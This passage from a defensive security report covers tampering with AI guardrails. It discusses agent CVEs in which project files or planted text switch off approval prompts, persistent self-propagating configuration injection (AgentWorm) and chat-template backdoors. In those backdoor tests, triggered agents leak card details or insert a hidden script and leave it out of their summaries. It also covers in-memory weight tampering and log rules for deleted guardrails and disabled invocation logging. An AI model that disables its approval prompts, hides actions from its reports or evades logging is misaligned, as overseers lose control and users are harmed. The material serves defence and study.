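| Effect | Project code runs before the user agrees to trust the project | The user's API key can reach the attacker before the user agrees to trust the project | The attacker can run code on the victim's computer |
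| Fix | Version 1.0.111 | Version 2.0.65 | Microsoft's patch |

MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) attributes the first flaw to a bug in Claude Code's trust prompt, which asks at startup whether the user trusts the project. Accounts differ on which settings were involved. According to Li and colleagues, the entry covers commands that a project could set to run automatically, as well as a file that could approve all the project's tool servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* applies the CVE number only to the tool servers and lists the project's settings file as a separate flaw. MITRE's description mentions neither the tool servers nor the settings file.

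In the second case, a project's settings file could redirect Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* says that Claude Code read the file and sent requests before it showed the trust prompt. The server address isn't a guardrail, but redirecting requests could expose the user's API key, which would give the attacker the kind of access that Storm-2139 allegedly used. NVD rates this flaw's severity at 5.3 out of 10, while *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the first flaw at 8.7 on the same scale.

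Neither Claude Code case required the model to follow a planted instruction. The program loaded the project's file as settings, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped the attack. The attacker didn't need to edit anything on the victim's computer, because the file was already malicious when the project arrived.

The Copilot flaw began with a prompt injection, according to a post on the security blog Embrace The Red that is linked from Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-53773*. The post describes how planted text leads Copilot to switch off its own approval prompts in the editor's settings file, after which it can run commands without asking. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* describes the flaw only as command injection that allows an attacker to run code locally. Zhong and colleagues cite three reports of agents changing an editor's security settings, which may include this one.

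Claude Code received both of its fixes through automatic updates, so only people who update manually had to act. According to Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2025-53773*, customers had to act to fix the Copilot flaw. An update doesn't necessarily restore a setting that an attacker has already changed, so a company should check the settings as well as the software version.

### Persistence in the taxonomy for agent skills

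Li and colleagues sort the threats from agent skills into seven categories with 19 scenarios. One category, persistence, contains two scenarios. A skill can write harmful text into instruction files such as AGENTS.md, or it can alter configuration files, for example to approve dangerous operations in advance. Either change can affect sessions in which the agent never uses the skill, and uninstalling the skill doesn't undo it. A company that finds a malicious skill therefore has to check every settings and instruction file that the skill could write to.

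They classify the two Claude Code flaws as altered configuration, although a malicious project could exploit them without any skill. Of the seven incidents they studied, they say only these two resulted from a defect in one program rather than from the design of skills in general. In their view, developers can address both persistence scenarios without changing the standard for skills. They propose using checksums to detect changed files and making configuration files read-only unless the user confirms an edit, but they tested neither measure.

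Making settings files read-only would stop an agent or a skill from rewriting them during a session. It would not prevent attacks like CVE-2025-59536, although Li and colleagues say it would, because in that case the malicious settings came with the project and would only be preserved. A checksum taken when the project arrived would not detect them either, since the files would still match it. A defence against such files has to work before the program loads them.

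The approval a user gives when installing a skill also continues to apply after the skill's author changes the files, as Li and colleagues point out. They suggest tying approval to a hash, a short code computed from the files that changes when the files change, but users would then have to approve every update. A hash also doesn't cover instructions stored outside those files. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security gained control of more than 26,000 agents with a skill that fetched its harmful instructions from an outside web page after the skill had passed review.

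### Keeping settings out of the agent's reach

The most direct protection is to store settings where the agent can't write. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who can message an agent could get its configuration changed. They made up to three attempts at each attack on OpenClaw and three similar agents, and used software in the operating system to record what happened to the files.

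The attack changed OpenClaw's configuration but failed against NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files. NemoClaw builds the configuration into the container's image, so the agent can't rewrite it. Because OpenClaw is the agent in both cases, the different results are good evidence that the container stopped the attack, though NemoClaw also adds other controls. The attack also failed against Nanobot, but only after Pirch and colleagues had switched on its sandbox, which is off by default and restricts the files its tools can reach. IronClaw also has a sandbox, but small mistakes in it left the configuration exposed.

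*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes AgentWorm, another test on OpenClaw. One message could lead an agent to write planted text into its startup configuration, act on it after a restart and pass it to other agents. The whole sequence succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models. The planted text remained after five restarts in all 90 trials that checked for this.

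*SkillGuard* (2026) tests enforced permission lists for skills. Its software blocks any action that a skill hasn't declared or that breaks the declared limits. The table compares these results with two protections that the studies discussed here don't measure.

| Protection | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration inside a container image | Pirch and colleagues | Attack changed OpenClaw's configuration but not NemoClaw's |
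| Sandbox that prevents writes to the configuration | AgentWorm | No complete attack succeeded |
| Written warnings to the agent | AgentWorm | Attack success fell from 65% to 37% |
| Instruction to wait for approval before editing its own files | Wang and colleagues | Accepted malicious changes fell from 87% to 5%, and legitimate ones from 100% to 6% |
| Enforced permission lists for skills | *SkillGuard* | Attack success fell from 35.3% to 20.7% for disguised instructions and from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious ones |
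| Trust prompt before a project's settings load | Vendor practice | No measured effect |
| Organisation-managed settings | Vendor practice | No measured effect |

The enforced barriers around the configuration worked best, but few people seem to use them. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations surveyed alongside the AgentWorm test had the sandbox enabled. Even with NemoClaw's container, Pirch and colleagues could alter the agent's memory and log files, so an attacker who can't change the settings might still erase evidence.

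The *SkillGuard* figures cover harmful actions in general, not only changes to settings. A permission list also can't be expected to stop an attack that needs only the permissions a skill has for its normal work. For example, a skill that legitimately edits configuration files could still make a harmful edit.

Wang and colleagues call the instruction in their test "file protection", but it doesn't lock the files. The agent still decided whether to write, and it rejected legitimate changes almost as often as malicious ones. Some of those legitimate changes may have been waiting for an approval that nobody gave during the test. The files also contained facts and preferences that a personal agent needs to update regularly. A permissions file needs far fewer changes, so the bank could lock it and leave the agent's notes writable, with much less loss of usefulness.

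A write-protected path is a file or folder that the agent can't change. The protection has to cover every way of writing to it. Coding agents usually have a built-in file editor and can also run commands, so a rule that applies only to the editor doesn't stop the agent from changing the file with a command. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, commands could bypass rules on built-in tools. Filters that look for dangerous commands are also unreliable, since many different commands can make the same change. The operating system, or a sandbox around the agent, can block the change itself.

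Trust prompts address malicious settings that arrive with a project. They work only if the program loads nothing from the project before the user answers. Claude Code failed to ensure this in both of the cases above. It also failed in a third case, described in MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), where plugins for Yarn, a tool that installs software packages, could run before the prompt. Anthropic fixed that flaw in version 1.0.39.

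Even when a trust prompt appears in time, its protection depends on the user's decision. Zhong and colleagues found 80 reports in which users had allowed actions automatically and 31 in which the approval request gave them too little information. Those requests concerned an agent's actions, but a trust prompt that doesn't show what a project's settings will change has the same weakness. A better prompt would show the bank's developer that the project's settings would run commands automatically or send her requests to a different address.

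Organisation-managed settings let a company set limits that a project's files can't override. The bank could require consent for commands on every developer's laptop and let projects add restrictions but not remove them. A project file that switched off consent would then have no effect, whether an attacker had supplied it or an injected agent had written it. The bank would have to store its settings where the developer's account can't change them, because an agent running under that account can usually write wherever she can. It would also have to cover every setting that matters, since requiring consent for commands wouldn't stop a project from redirecting requests meant for the model.

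### A file system built for agents

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sits between an agent and the computer's ordinary files. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original as it was until the user accepts the change. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files it changed and can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.

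YoloFS also applies access rules to files and folders. A rule can allow access, deny it, allow only reading, or ask the user before any access or only before writing. A folder's rule covers everything inside it unless a more specific rule applies. Because the rules apply to files rather than the wording of commands, the agent can't get around them by choosing a different command. The agent can't change the rules, approve its own requests or accept its own changes, because YoloFS takes those decisions only from the user.

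One test used 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as running a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code prevented the damage in only one task, by asking the user first. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job, but they stayed in the holding area, where the user could still reject them.

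A second test used 112 routine file tasks to check whether YoloFS interfered with ordinary work. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the average number of times it needed the user was 0.4 per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. Codex completed every task without YoloFS and also needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task.

These tests measured accidental damage in projects of 10 to 41 lines, not attacks on an agent's guardrails. In two of the three tasks where Claude Code accepted the damage, the command had overwritten configuration files, and the new contents looked reasonable for the task. An attacker would try to make a changed setting look just as reasonable. The user might still notice the change, but Zhong and colleagues didn't measure how often people do, and their own reports show that many users approve actions without looking closely.

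A read-only rule on the agent's permissions file would be safer for the bank's developer than relying on review, because YoloFS would block the edit. She would also have to protect the setting that makes the agent run its commands through YoloFS. If an attacker removed it, later commands would presumably reach her files directly.

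## Can the altered part arrive with a downloaded model or lie in the hardware?

A company can lock every setting it stores and still load an altered part from somebody else. The bank's customer assistant uses a rented model, but suppose another team at the bank downloads an open-weight model to summarise complaints on the bank's own servers. The downloaded file contains the model's weights and a chat template. If someone altered the template before the download, the bank installs the altered version without any change to the settings its staff wrote.

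### What a chat template does

Applications store a conversation as a list of messages from the system, the user and the assistant. The chat template turns that list into a single string of text for the model, with markers that show where each message begins. These markers must match the ones used in the model's training, or the model performs worse or fails to answer. The inference engine, the program that loads and runs the model, therefore applies the template to every request before passing it to the model.

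Templates can contain conditions and loops, which they need for tasks such as listing the available tools. A template can therefore also add text that neither the operator nor the user wrote.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, examines what an attacker could do with this ability. Developers usually release a model's weights at full size, and other people compress them into files that run on cheaper hardware. GGUF, a common format for these files, stores the template with the weights. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files, so people often get a model from somebody other than its developer.

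### Eighteen models with an altered template

The altered templates in the study contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. Here the condition is an ordinary trigger phrase that users might type on their own, such as a request for a precise answer. When the phrase appears, the template adds the attacker's instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt. Otherwise, it produces exactly the same text as the original template.

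Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the original or altered template, and with or without the phrase. Accuracy averaged 89.6% with the original template and no phrase, and 14.8% with the altered template and the phrase. With only the phrase or only the altered template, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The phrase probably caused most of that change, since the altered template leaves the text unchanged when the phrase is absent.

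The wrong answers were fluent and believable. For example, a model wrote that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. Regular test prompts would not reveal the backdoor unless one happened to contain the trigger phrase.

Guo and Cai had already found that models readily follow plain instructions in an altered system prompt, so it isn't surprising that they also follow an instruction added by a template. Within the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families, the larger models followed the added instruction more often, and accuracy fell to 0.2% on the largest Llama model. Fogel and colleagues infer that more capable models will be more exposed because they follow instructions more faithfully, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link. The Qwen3 models fit the pattern poorly. Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% of questions correctly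 under attack, far more than Qwen 2.5 models of similar size.

In further tests, the hidden instruction was for the model to include the attacker's web address in its answer, or for an agent to do something its user hadn't asked for.

| Test | Models | Without the attack | With the altered template and the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions | 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Attacker's address included visibly | 18 | 0% | 90% |
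| Address hidden in the reply's code | 18 | 0% | 81% |
| Address included in encoded form | 18 | 0% | 67% |
| Agent does the attacker's task, AgentDojo | Mistral-8B | At most 0.8% | 60.9% |
| The same | GPT-OSS-20B | At most 0.8% | 68.9% |
| The same | Qwen3-8B | At most 0.8% | 19.2% |
| Agent uses the attacker's tool, Agent Security Bench | GPT-OSS-20B | 17.2% | 33.5% |

The abstract gives success rates above 80% for the web addresses, which is true of the visible and hidden forms but not the encoded one. The agent tests cover 3,868 episodes, which equals 967 tasks under four conditions, so the count may be for one model rather than all three combined.

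Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's low rate to how it reasons before acting. In most failed attacks, its reasoning either covered only the user's task or ran out of room before it was finished. They don't count this as a safety property, though an operator might still reasonably value the model's tendency to focus on the user's task.

The team also tried altered templates with two widely used agent programs. In all four runs of a shopping test, the agent sent the customer's (invented) card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In a programming test of five runs, the agent inserted a link to an outside script into a web application and didn't mention it in its summary of the work. When somebody opened the application, the script copied login data from the browser. Neither agent misbehaved in the runs without the trigger. The tests were small, but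 they show that the harm can reach people who never used the model.

Changing the inference engine made little difference, because every engine runs the template in the file. Fogel and colleagues repeated the model tests on four engines with three of the 18 models, and the success rates differed by less than 5% on average.

### Why input filters miss the added text

Suppose the bank's filter scores each complaint before the application passes it to the inference engine. The complaint contains, at most, a harmless phrase. The template adds the attacker's instruction later, inside the engine, so the filter never receives it. Defences that mark documents and tool results as untrusted don't help either, because the instruction is in the part of the text reserved for the operator.

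Marking untrusted content made no measurable difference on AgentDojo. On Agent Security Bench, the attack succeeded against Mistral-8B in 83.0% of cases without a defence, 78.7% when untrusted content was marked off, and 82.0% when reminders of the task were placed around tool results. Explicit warnings to the model lowered the rate to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

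The paper's abstract describes the added text as "architecturally unreachable" by defences at the input. This is true of a filter that runs before the template, but one that scores the finished text would receive the added instruction too. Output filters and tool permissions also keep working, though the tests included neither.

The team uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face, and the platform's automated scans for malware, unsafe file contents and known weaknesses raised no warning. The published evidence is a screenshot of one completed scan, and the team deleted the files afterwards. The scanners worked as designed, but none examined the instructions in a template.

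Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it wasn't a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on a user's own computer, said that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

### The access each attack needs

Fogel and colleagues compare altered templates with three other classes of attack. The table gives the main entries from their comparison. They call the second row "system-prompt injection", meaning that an attacker changes the system prompt itself.

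| Attack | Needs access to training | Needs control of the deployment | Needs access while the system runs | Persists when the model reloads | Input defences can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Altered system prompt | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Direct prompt injection | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Altered chat template | No | No | No | Yes | No |

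Several of these entries depend on how a company has built its system. An altered system prompt disappears at the next restart if the attacker changed it only on its way to the model. If the bank stores the prompt in a database, the application will read the altered row after every restart. The attacker needs only write access to that row. A developer may also make an unauthorised edit in the code repository before the system is running. Prompt injection can persist too, when an assistant saves the planted text in its memory.

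The entries for altered templates leave out what the victim has to do. An attacker can do without access to the bank only if the bank's team chooses the attacker's file. If the team gets the file from the original developer, or has the engine use the team's own template, the altered one never runs. According to the notes on repeating the study's shopping test, the engine in that test loads the altered template from a separate file, which someone who only publishes a model couldn't arrange. The model should receive the same text whether the template is bundled or separate, so the result probably stands. Loading a separate template is more useful to defenders, who can replace a bundled template with one they have checked.

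### Checking templates, and putting safety rules in them

An earlier flaw, CVE-2024-34359, let a malicious template run arbitrary code on the computer that loaded it. Engine developers can fix that by restricting what template code may do. This restriction doesn't stop the attack described here, because templates are supposed to add text.

A company can instead compare a downloaded template with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this and shows any lines that differ. They expect it to expose even partly disguised backdoors but consider it impractical on a large scale, because many organisations alter templates for good reasons and the tool would flag those changes too.

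That objection is much weaker for a single company. The bank's team could review the differences once, approve a version and afterwards check only that the template still matches it. The task may be manageable even for Hugging Face, because the 1.8 million files contain only 3,130 distinct templates. Reviewers could examine each one once and then look only at new ones, though they would still have to recognise a backdoor when they saw it.

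Platforms could also scan templates for the combination of features typical of a backdoor. According to Fogel and colleagues, such a scanner would have flagged both altered files they checked it against, but an attacker who expected the scan could disguise the code.

A template's position makes it dangerous when altered, but also makes it a good place for safety rules, since users can't edit it. Fogel and colleagues tested this on one model from each family, using 100 known jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless questions. With safety rules in both the system prompt and the template, the models refused jailbreaks 12.5% more often on average than with neither, and they refused none of the harmless questions. Some of that gain comes from the system prompt. The rules are meant to counter jailbreaks and don't protect against someone who replaces the template.

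Once a company puts safety rules in a template, the template becomes part of its guardrail configuration. An intruder who replaces it with the developer's original removes those rules, and a comparison with the developer's version would not reveal the change. The company has to compare the live template with its own approved copy.

### Changing a model while it is in memory

An attacker with access to the right hardware can alter a model without changing any file. CNN reported on 29 October 2026 that researchers at Eclypsium, a company that sells protection for hardware and firmware, had remotely changed a model's weights while it was running. In one test described in the story (carried by Scripps News as *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*), the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a chatbot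 told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

Eclypsium did the work with the chip company NVIDIA, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026). The research report also warns of less visible effects. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes a passage on biasing a model towards insecure code, and identifies the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target.

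The demonstrated attack requires far more access than a chat window or a stolen API key provides. The attacker generally has to be on a network that reaches one of two small computers attached to the server. These are the data processing unit (DPU), which handles the server's networking and security, and the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets staff administer the server remotely. Some of the server's protections also have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can then read and change the server's memory in less than a minute.

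There is good evidence that these devices have flaws. In the conference talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov presents a way past the check that should allow only approved software to start on an NVIDIA DPU, and then an attack from the DPU on the server's memory. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own security team found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and wrote nine working exploits. It is less clear how often an intruder could reach such a device in a well-run data centre and also find the memory protections switched off.

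An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the scenarios were hypothetical, that the industry already knew about them, and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Two outside experts who reviewed the findings for CNN thought them credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other attacks through direct memory access. The findings' contribution is therefore to show what a known method can do to a model's answers. CNN gives no success rate, and Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject.

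NVIDIA recommends putting security controls on the DPU, because an attacker who has taken over the server can't tamper with them there. Lyakhov's attack begins on the DPU, so it doesn't contradict this reasoning, but it means that a company following the advice has to protect the DPU at least as carefully as the server.

For a defender, the main difference from configuration tampering is that after a change in memory, the system prompt, filter thresholds, tool permissions and model file on disk all still match their approved copies. The attacker can also alter the model's trained refusals, which are in the weights and can't be changed through settings, though the examples CNN describes are of biased or bad answers, not of a model that has stopped refusing. Reloading the model from a clean file should restore the weights, but an attacker who still controls the DPU could change them again.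 According to Eclypsium, malicious code in a BMC can survive even a reinstall of the operating system.

A bank that rents its model can't inspect the provider's servers for any of this. A prototype called FlashProve, from Anthropic and several partners, might eventually let customers check the replies instead. The provider first commits to a fixed set of weights, and FlashProve then produces a mathematical proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. A reply from altered weights should fail the check.

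The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that, on a model with 400 billion parameters, generating replies with proofs took about 72 times as much computing per chip as ordinary use. Proving one randomly chosen reply in 1,000 would add only about 7%, but could easily miss a change that affects only a few subjects. A proof about the weights also wouldn't expose an altered chat template, because changing the template leaves the weights as the developer published them.

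## How is tampering detected, and how does that differ from detecting a jailbreak?

A jailbreak leaves evidence in prompts and replies, and somebody has to judge what the text means. Tampering with a stored setting leaves a record of the change, or a difference between the live setting and its approved copy. Software can find either without interpreting text, but it usually can't tell whether the person who made the change was authorized to.

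Suppose a customer gets the bank's assistant to write a phishing email by saying it is for a staff training course. The log contains the request and the email, but nothing in it marks the exchange as a jailbreak. The filter would have blocked the request if it had recognised it, so the filter's records are better evidence of failed attempts than of successful ones. To identify the jailbreak, an investigator has to read the conversation or have another model read it.

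If an intruder instead uses an engineer's login to set the filter's threshold to 1, the change record shows the new value. The bank only has to find out whether the engineer made the change and whether anyone approved it.

Changes to settings are also much rarer than messages. If the assistant receives 100,000 messages a day and a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of them, the bank gets 50 false alarms a day. If staff change the guardrail configuration four times a week, a rule that reports every change produces four alerts a week, and the bank can ask the named person about each one. (The figures are invented.)

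### What the logs on Amazon's cloud contain

On Bedrock, tampering and jailbreaks leave evidence in different logs. CloudTrail, which records actions in a customer's AWS account, logs changes to settings by default, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. Each entry includes the time, login, source address and request details. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* explains that customers can look back 90 days and need to set up a separate trail to keep a longer record. Without one, a bank that discovers an altered guardrail four months after the change won't find a record of it in CloudTrail.

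CloudTrail also logs calls to a model, but without the prompt or the reply. Those go to the model invocation log, which the customer has to switch on. This log can expose a jailbreak quickly. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes intruders who ran a sexual role-play service through other companies' access to hosted models and used common jailbreaks to get past the content filtering. Full records of prompts and replies soon revealed what they were doing.

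Customers can also pay to log a guardrail's result for each message. In a sample entry from AWS, two guardrails checked a message, one attached by the application and one enforced by the organisation. The entry combines their results without showing which guardrail produced which. If someone had loosened one guardrail, the other might still block the message, and the bank couldn't tell from this entry which one had stopped working. A more detailed trace, where available, shows each guardrail's results separately.

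Counting blocked messages can help detect both jailbreak attempts and tampering. AWS re:Post's *Troubleshooting and monitoring Amazon Bedrock Guardrails usage with Amazon CloudWatch* recommends using guardrail metrics to spot unusual jailbreak attempts and to check that the guardrail works. A rise in blocked messages may mean that somebody is trying jailbreaks, while a sudden fall with the same amount of traffic may mean that somebody has loosened the filter. A fall may also mean that fewer people are sending harmful requests, so it is a reason to check the settings but not proof of tampering.

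### Published rules for changed guardrails

A log rule is a saved search that raises an alert when it finds a matching entry. The rule from Elastic, which makes security-monitoring software, runs every five minutes and searches the last six minutes of CloudTrail entries. It matches four events:

- someone deletes a guardrail
- someone updates a guardrail
- someone removes the setting that enforces a guardrail centrally
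- someone creates or overwrites that setting.

Elastic rates the alert as medium severity. The rule is called *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened*, but it doesn't compare the old settings with the new ones, so an update that makes the filter stricter raises the same alert as one that loosens it. This is useful because an intruder may want to block honest customers. Elastic leaves it to an analyst to inspect the request, work out what changed and look for an approved change request. The analyst will also need the previous settings, so the bank should keep a copy.

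The original version, from June 2026, alerted on every successful change of these four kinds. According to the rule's text from Elastic, the version of 25 September skips changes made through Terraform, a tool that applies settings from files. This probably removes many alerts about routine work, but a bank that uses the rule now needs another way to check those changes. It could require a colleague to review the Terraform files and regularly compare the live guardrail with them.

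Other published rules cover less. Two by Pedrinazzi, both dated 10 July 2026, are written in Sigma, an open format for log rules that companies can convert for their own monitoring software. *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Updated* detects updates, and *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted* detects deletions. They don't require the attempt to have succeeded, so they should also match refused attempts. Neither covers central enforcement.

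Splunk's rule *AWS Bedrock Delete GuardRails* detects only the deletion of a guardrail. It runs once an hour and ignores the most recent ten minutes, so an alert comes between 10 and 70 minutes after the deletion. The rule is off until a customer enables it. None of the five rules in Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Security* collection covers a guardrail that someone has loosened.

Elastic and Splunk suggest exempting people who regularly manage guardrails. That would reduce false alarms, but the bank would get no alert if one of those people misused their access or an intruder stole their login. Matching each change to an approved request takes more work but doesn't exempt anyone.

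Attacks are easier to separate from routine work when the type of login already makes the change suspicious. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action* detects the use of API keys to delete guardrails or models, or to change the logging of model calls. These keys are meant for calling models, so there is rarely a good reason to use them for any of this. Elastic rates these alerts high severity and raises them even when AWS refuses the request.

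In its explanation of that rule, Elastic claims that the default policy for these keys also lets them disable logging. The April 2026 version of the policy doesn't include permission to delete the logging settings, so AWS should refuse any attempt to do so, but the rule would still report it. The rule doesn't match updates to a guardrail, which the default policy does allow. A bank therefore also needs the general guardrail rule to detect someone using a key to loosen a filter.

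### When someone switches off the log

An intruder who disables the invocation log deprives a company of the evidence it would use to find jailbreaks. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, reported that intruders with stolen cloud credentials checked whether prompt logging was on. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* adds that attackers try to disable logging when they find it on, but gives no figures.

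Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* (2026) is a high-severity rule that matches both deleted and overwritten logging settings. An intruder who overwrites the settings can send logs of customers' conversations to storage that the bank doesn't monitor, while logging still appears to be on. Elastic advises treating the redirected data as exposed. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Delete Model Invocation Logging Configuration* and Datadog's *Amazon Bedrock model invocations disabled* match only deletion.

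Losing this log can also hide some tampering. Suppose someone edits the bank's application so that it stops attaching the guardrail to its calls. The guardrail itself hasn't changed, so CloudTrail records no change to it. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* (2024) could detect the result, since it looks for more than five calls by one user without a guardrail, and the bank's application would soon make that many. But the rule reads the invocation log, so it finds nothing if that log is off.

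The bank can check that the invocation log is working by comparing the number of log entries with the number of model calls recorded in CloudTrail. If calls continue but log entries stop, the log has failed or someone has disabled it. Streamed replies add a second CloudTrail entry when they finish, so AWS warns customers to count only the entries for the calls themselves.

Switching the log back on doesn't recover the missing prompts and replies. CloudTrail should still show when the gap began and whose login was used to turn off the log, and the bank's application may have kept its own copy of the conversations. Without that copy, investigators can show that someone tampered with the settings but not what anyone did with the assistant while the log was off.

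### How well have these rules been tested?

None of these companies has published a false-alarm rate for its rules. Splunk comes closest to publishing test results. Both of its rules pass validation tests, as well as unit and integration tests that use sample log data. This is good evidence that the searches run and find the right kind of entry, but the tests don't measure how many alerts at a real company would come from ordinary administration.

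| Rule | What raises an alert | Severity | Published information on reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic, guardrails | Update or deletion, or a change to central enforcement | Medium | Alert volume unknown |
| Pedrinazzi, two rules | Update or deletion | Medium | Marked as experimental |
| Splunk, guardrails | Deletion | Not given | Passes tests on sample data |
| Elastic, API keys | Deletion of guardrails or models, or a change to logging, using an API key | High | None |
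| Elastic, logging | Deletion or overwriting of the logging settings | High | Alert volume low |
| Splunk, logging | Deletion of the logging settings | Not given | Passes tests on sample data |

Elastic publishes a label for how many alerts a rule typically produces. Elastic's *Prebuilt rule components* explains that the company derives this label from data across its customers' systems, and that "Unknown" usually means a rule is new or runs in too few places. A low number of alerts doesn't mean that most of them are correct. For example, if the logging rule raised only two alerts a year at the bank, both during planned maintenance, both would be false alarms.

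These rules match named events, so they should catch nearly every logged event on their lists. A missed attack is more likely to involve a change the rules don't cover, or an alert that an analyst dismisses as routine. Splunk's tests don't measure how often either happens.

Elastic has a similar detection rule, *AWS Bedrock Automated Reasoning Safety Policy Tampering*, for Automated Reasoning policies, which check a model's replies against formal rules. It excludes routine work on test cases because Elastic sees no way to abuse it. Excluding changes by type reduces false alarms without exempting any login, but it depends on Elastic being right about which changes are harmless.

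### Comparing files with an approved copy

File integrity monitoring is an older method that companies already use for important system files. The software stores a hash of each approved file as a baseline. It later hashes the live file and raises an alert if the two hashes differ. At the bank, this could cover a system prompt stored in a file, the agent's permissions file and the approval setting.

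Netwrix's *The AI jailbreak problem isn't going away* (2026) describes a commercial version called Change Tracker. It monitors Windows and Linux servers for changes as they happen and records the time and user account for each one. It can also import approved change requests from a company's ticket system and then alert only on changes that don't match a request.

A hash shows that a file has changed but not how. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt and deleting the rule on refunds both produce a new hash, so someone has to read what changed. Even if the bank approved the spelling correction, an intruder might have changed another line in the same period, so the reviewer should compare the text with what the bank approved, not just check that a ticket exists for that day.

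Software could compare some settings with the approved copy. Bedrock's filter strengths run from none to high, so a script can report any category set below its approved strength. Changes to a blocked topic or a system prompt are harder for software to judge, because a small change in wording can have a large effect on the model or none.

The baseline also has to come from a clean file, since a file that was already malicious when the baseline was recorded will match it. The user account in the record may not show who caused an edit, because a manipulated agent edits files under its user's name.

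Comparisons and change logs can each reveal some tampering that the other misses. If somebody loosened a filter at noon and restored it an hour later, a nightly comparison would miss it, but CloudTrail would log both changes. A comparison can find an edit that no log recorded.

### Is jailbreak risk mostly a configuration problem?

A Netwrix post claims that many of the most dangerous jailbreak methods "don't target the model at all" but instead target the settings and logs around it. It argues that someone who can disable a safety control doesn't need a clever prompt. Others have repeated a stronger version of the claim, that jailbreak risk is mainly a matter of configuration integrity.

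Netwrix cites no incident, count or test to support this claim. Dan Piazza, who wrote the post, is a product owner at the company, and the post promotes Change Tracker as the remedy. He also writes, without giving an example, that attackers are already looking for unmonitored configuration files. Two breaches that sometimes appear alongside the claim don't support it, because neither account mentions an altered guardrail. The DeepSeek breach exposed log entries and secret keys, and at Schneider Electric, attackers used exposed credentials to take 40 gigabytes of data from a project-management system.

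The prompt logs that Cisco Talos collected suggest the opposite, since the attackers in them mostly relied on making false claims and splitting up their tasks. Part of what Netwrix describes has better support. Someone changed Grok's system prompt without authority, and the Copilot flaw let planted text switch off an agent's approval prompts. These cases show that tampering happens and can be serious, but not that it is more common than jailbreaking or does more harm overall. The small number of public cases does not show that tampering is rare either, since other cases may have gone unnoticed.

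The disagreement is partly about the definition of "jailbreak". If the term includes any change to a safety mechanism, as in MITRE's definition, then configuration necessarily accounts for some of the risk. Netwrix's advice to monitor prompts, filters and logging settings is sensible under either definition, but a bank that followed only that advice could not detect a customer who persuaded the assistant to write a phishing email.

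### Scheduled test prompts

The bank can also look for the effects of tampering by regularly sending its assistant harmful requests and counting how many succeed. Suppose it sends 20 every night and normally 2% of such requests get a harmful answer. It raises an alarm if three or more succeed. (All the rates in this example are invented.)

If each request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of an alarm is one minus the chances of zero, one and two successes:

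A(p) = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰ − 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ − 190p²(1 − p)¹⁸.

There are 20 ways to have one success among 20 requests, and 190 ways to have two. At the normal success rate of 2%, the chances of zero, one and two successes are 66.8%, 27.2% and 5.3%. That leaves about a 0.7% chance of three or more successes, which would cause between two and three false alarms a year. If tampering raises the success rate to 30%, the chance of an alarm on the first night is about 96%.

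Smaller changes are harder to detect. The table compares the test with a larger one on the loosened and deleted filters from the earlier example.

| State of the system | Success rate | Alarm with 20 prompts (three or more succeed) | Alarm with 100 prompts (seven or more succeed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
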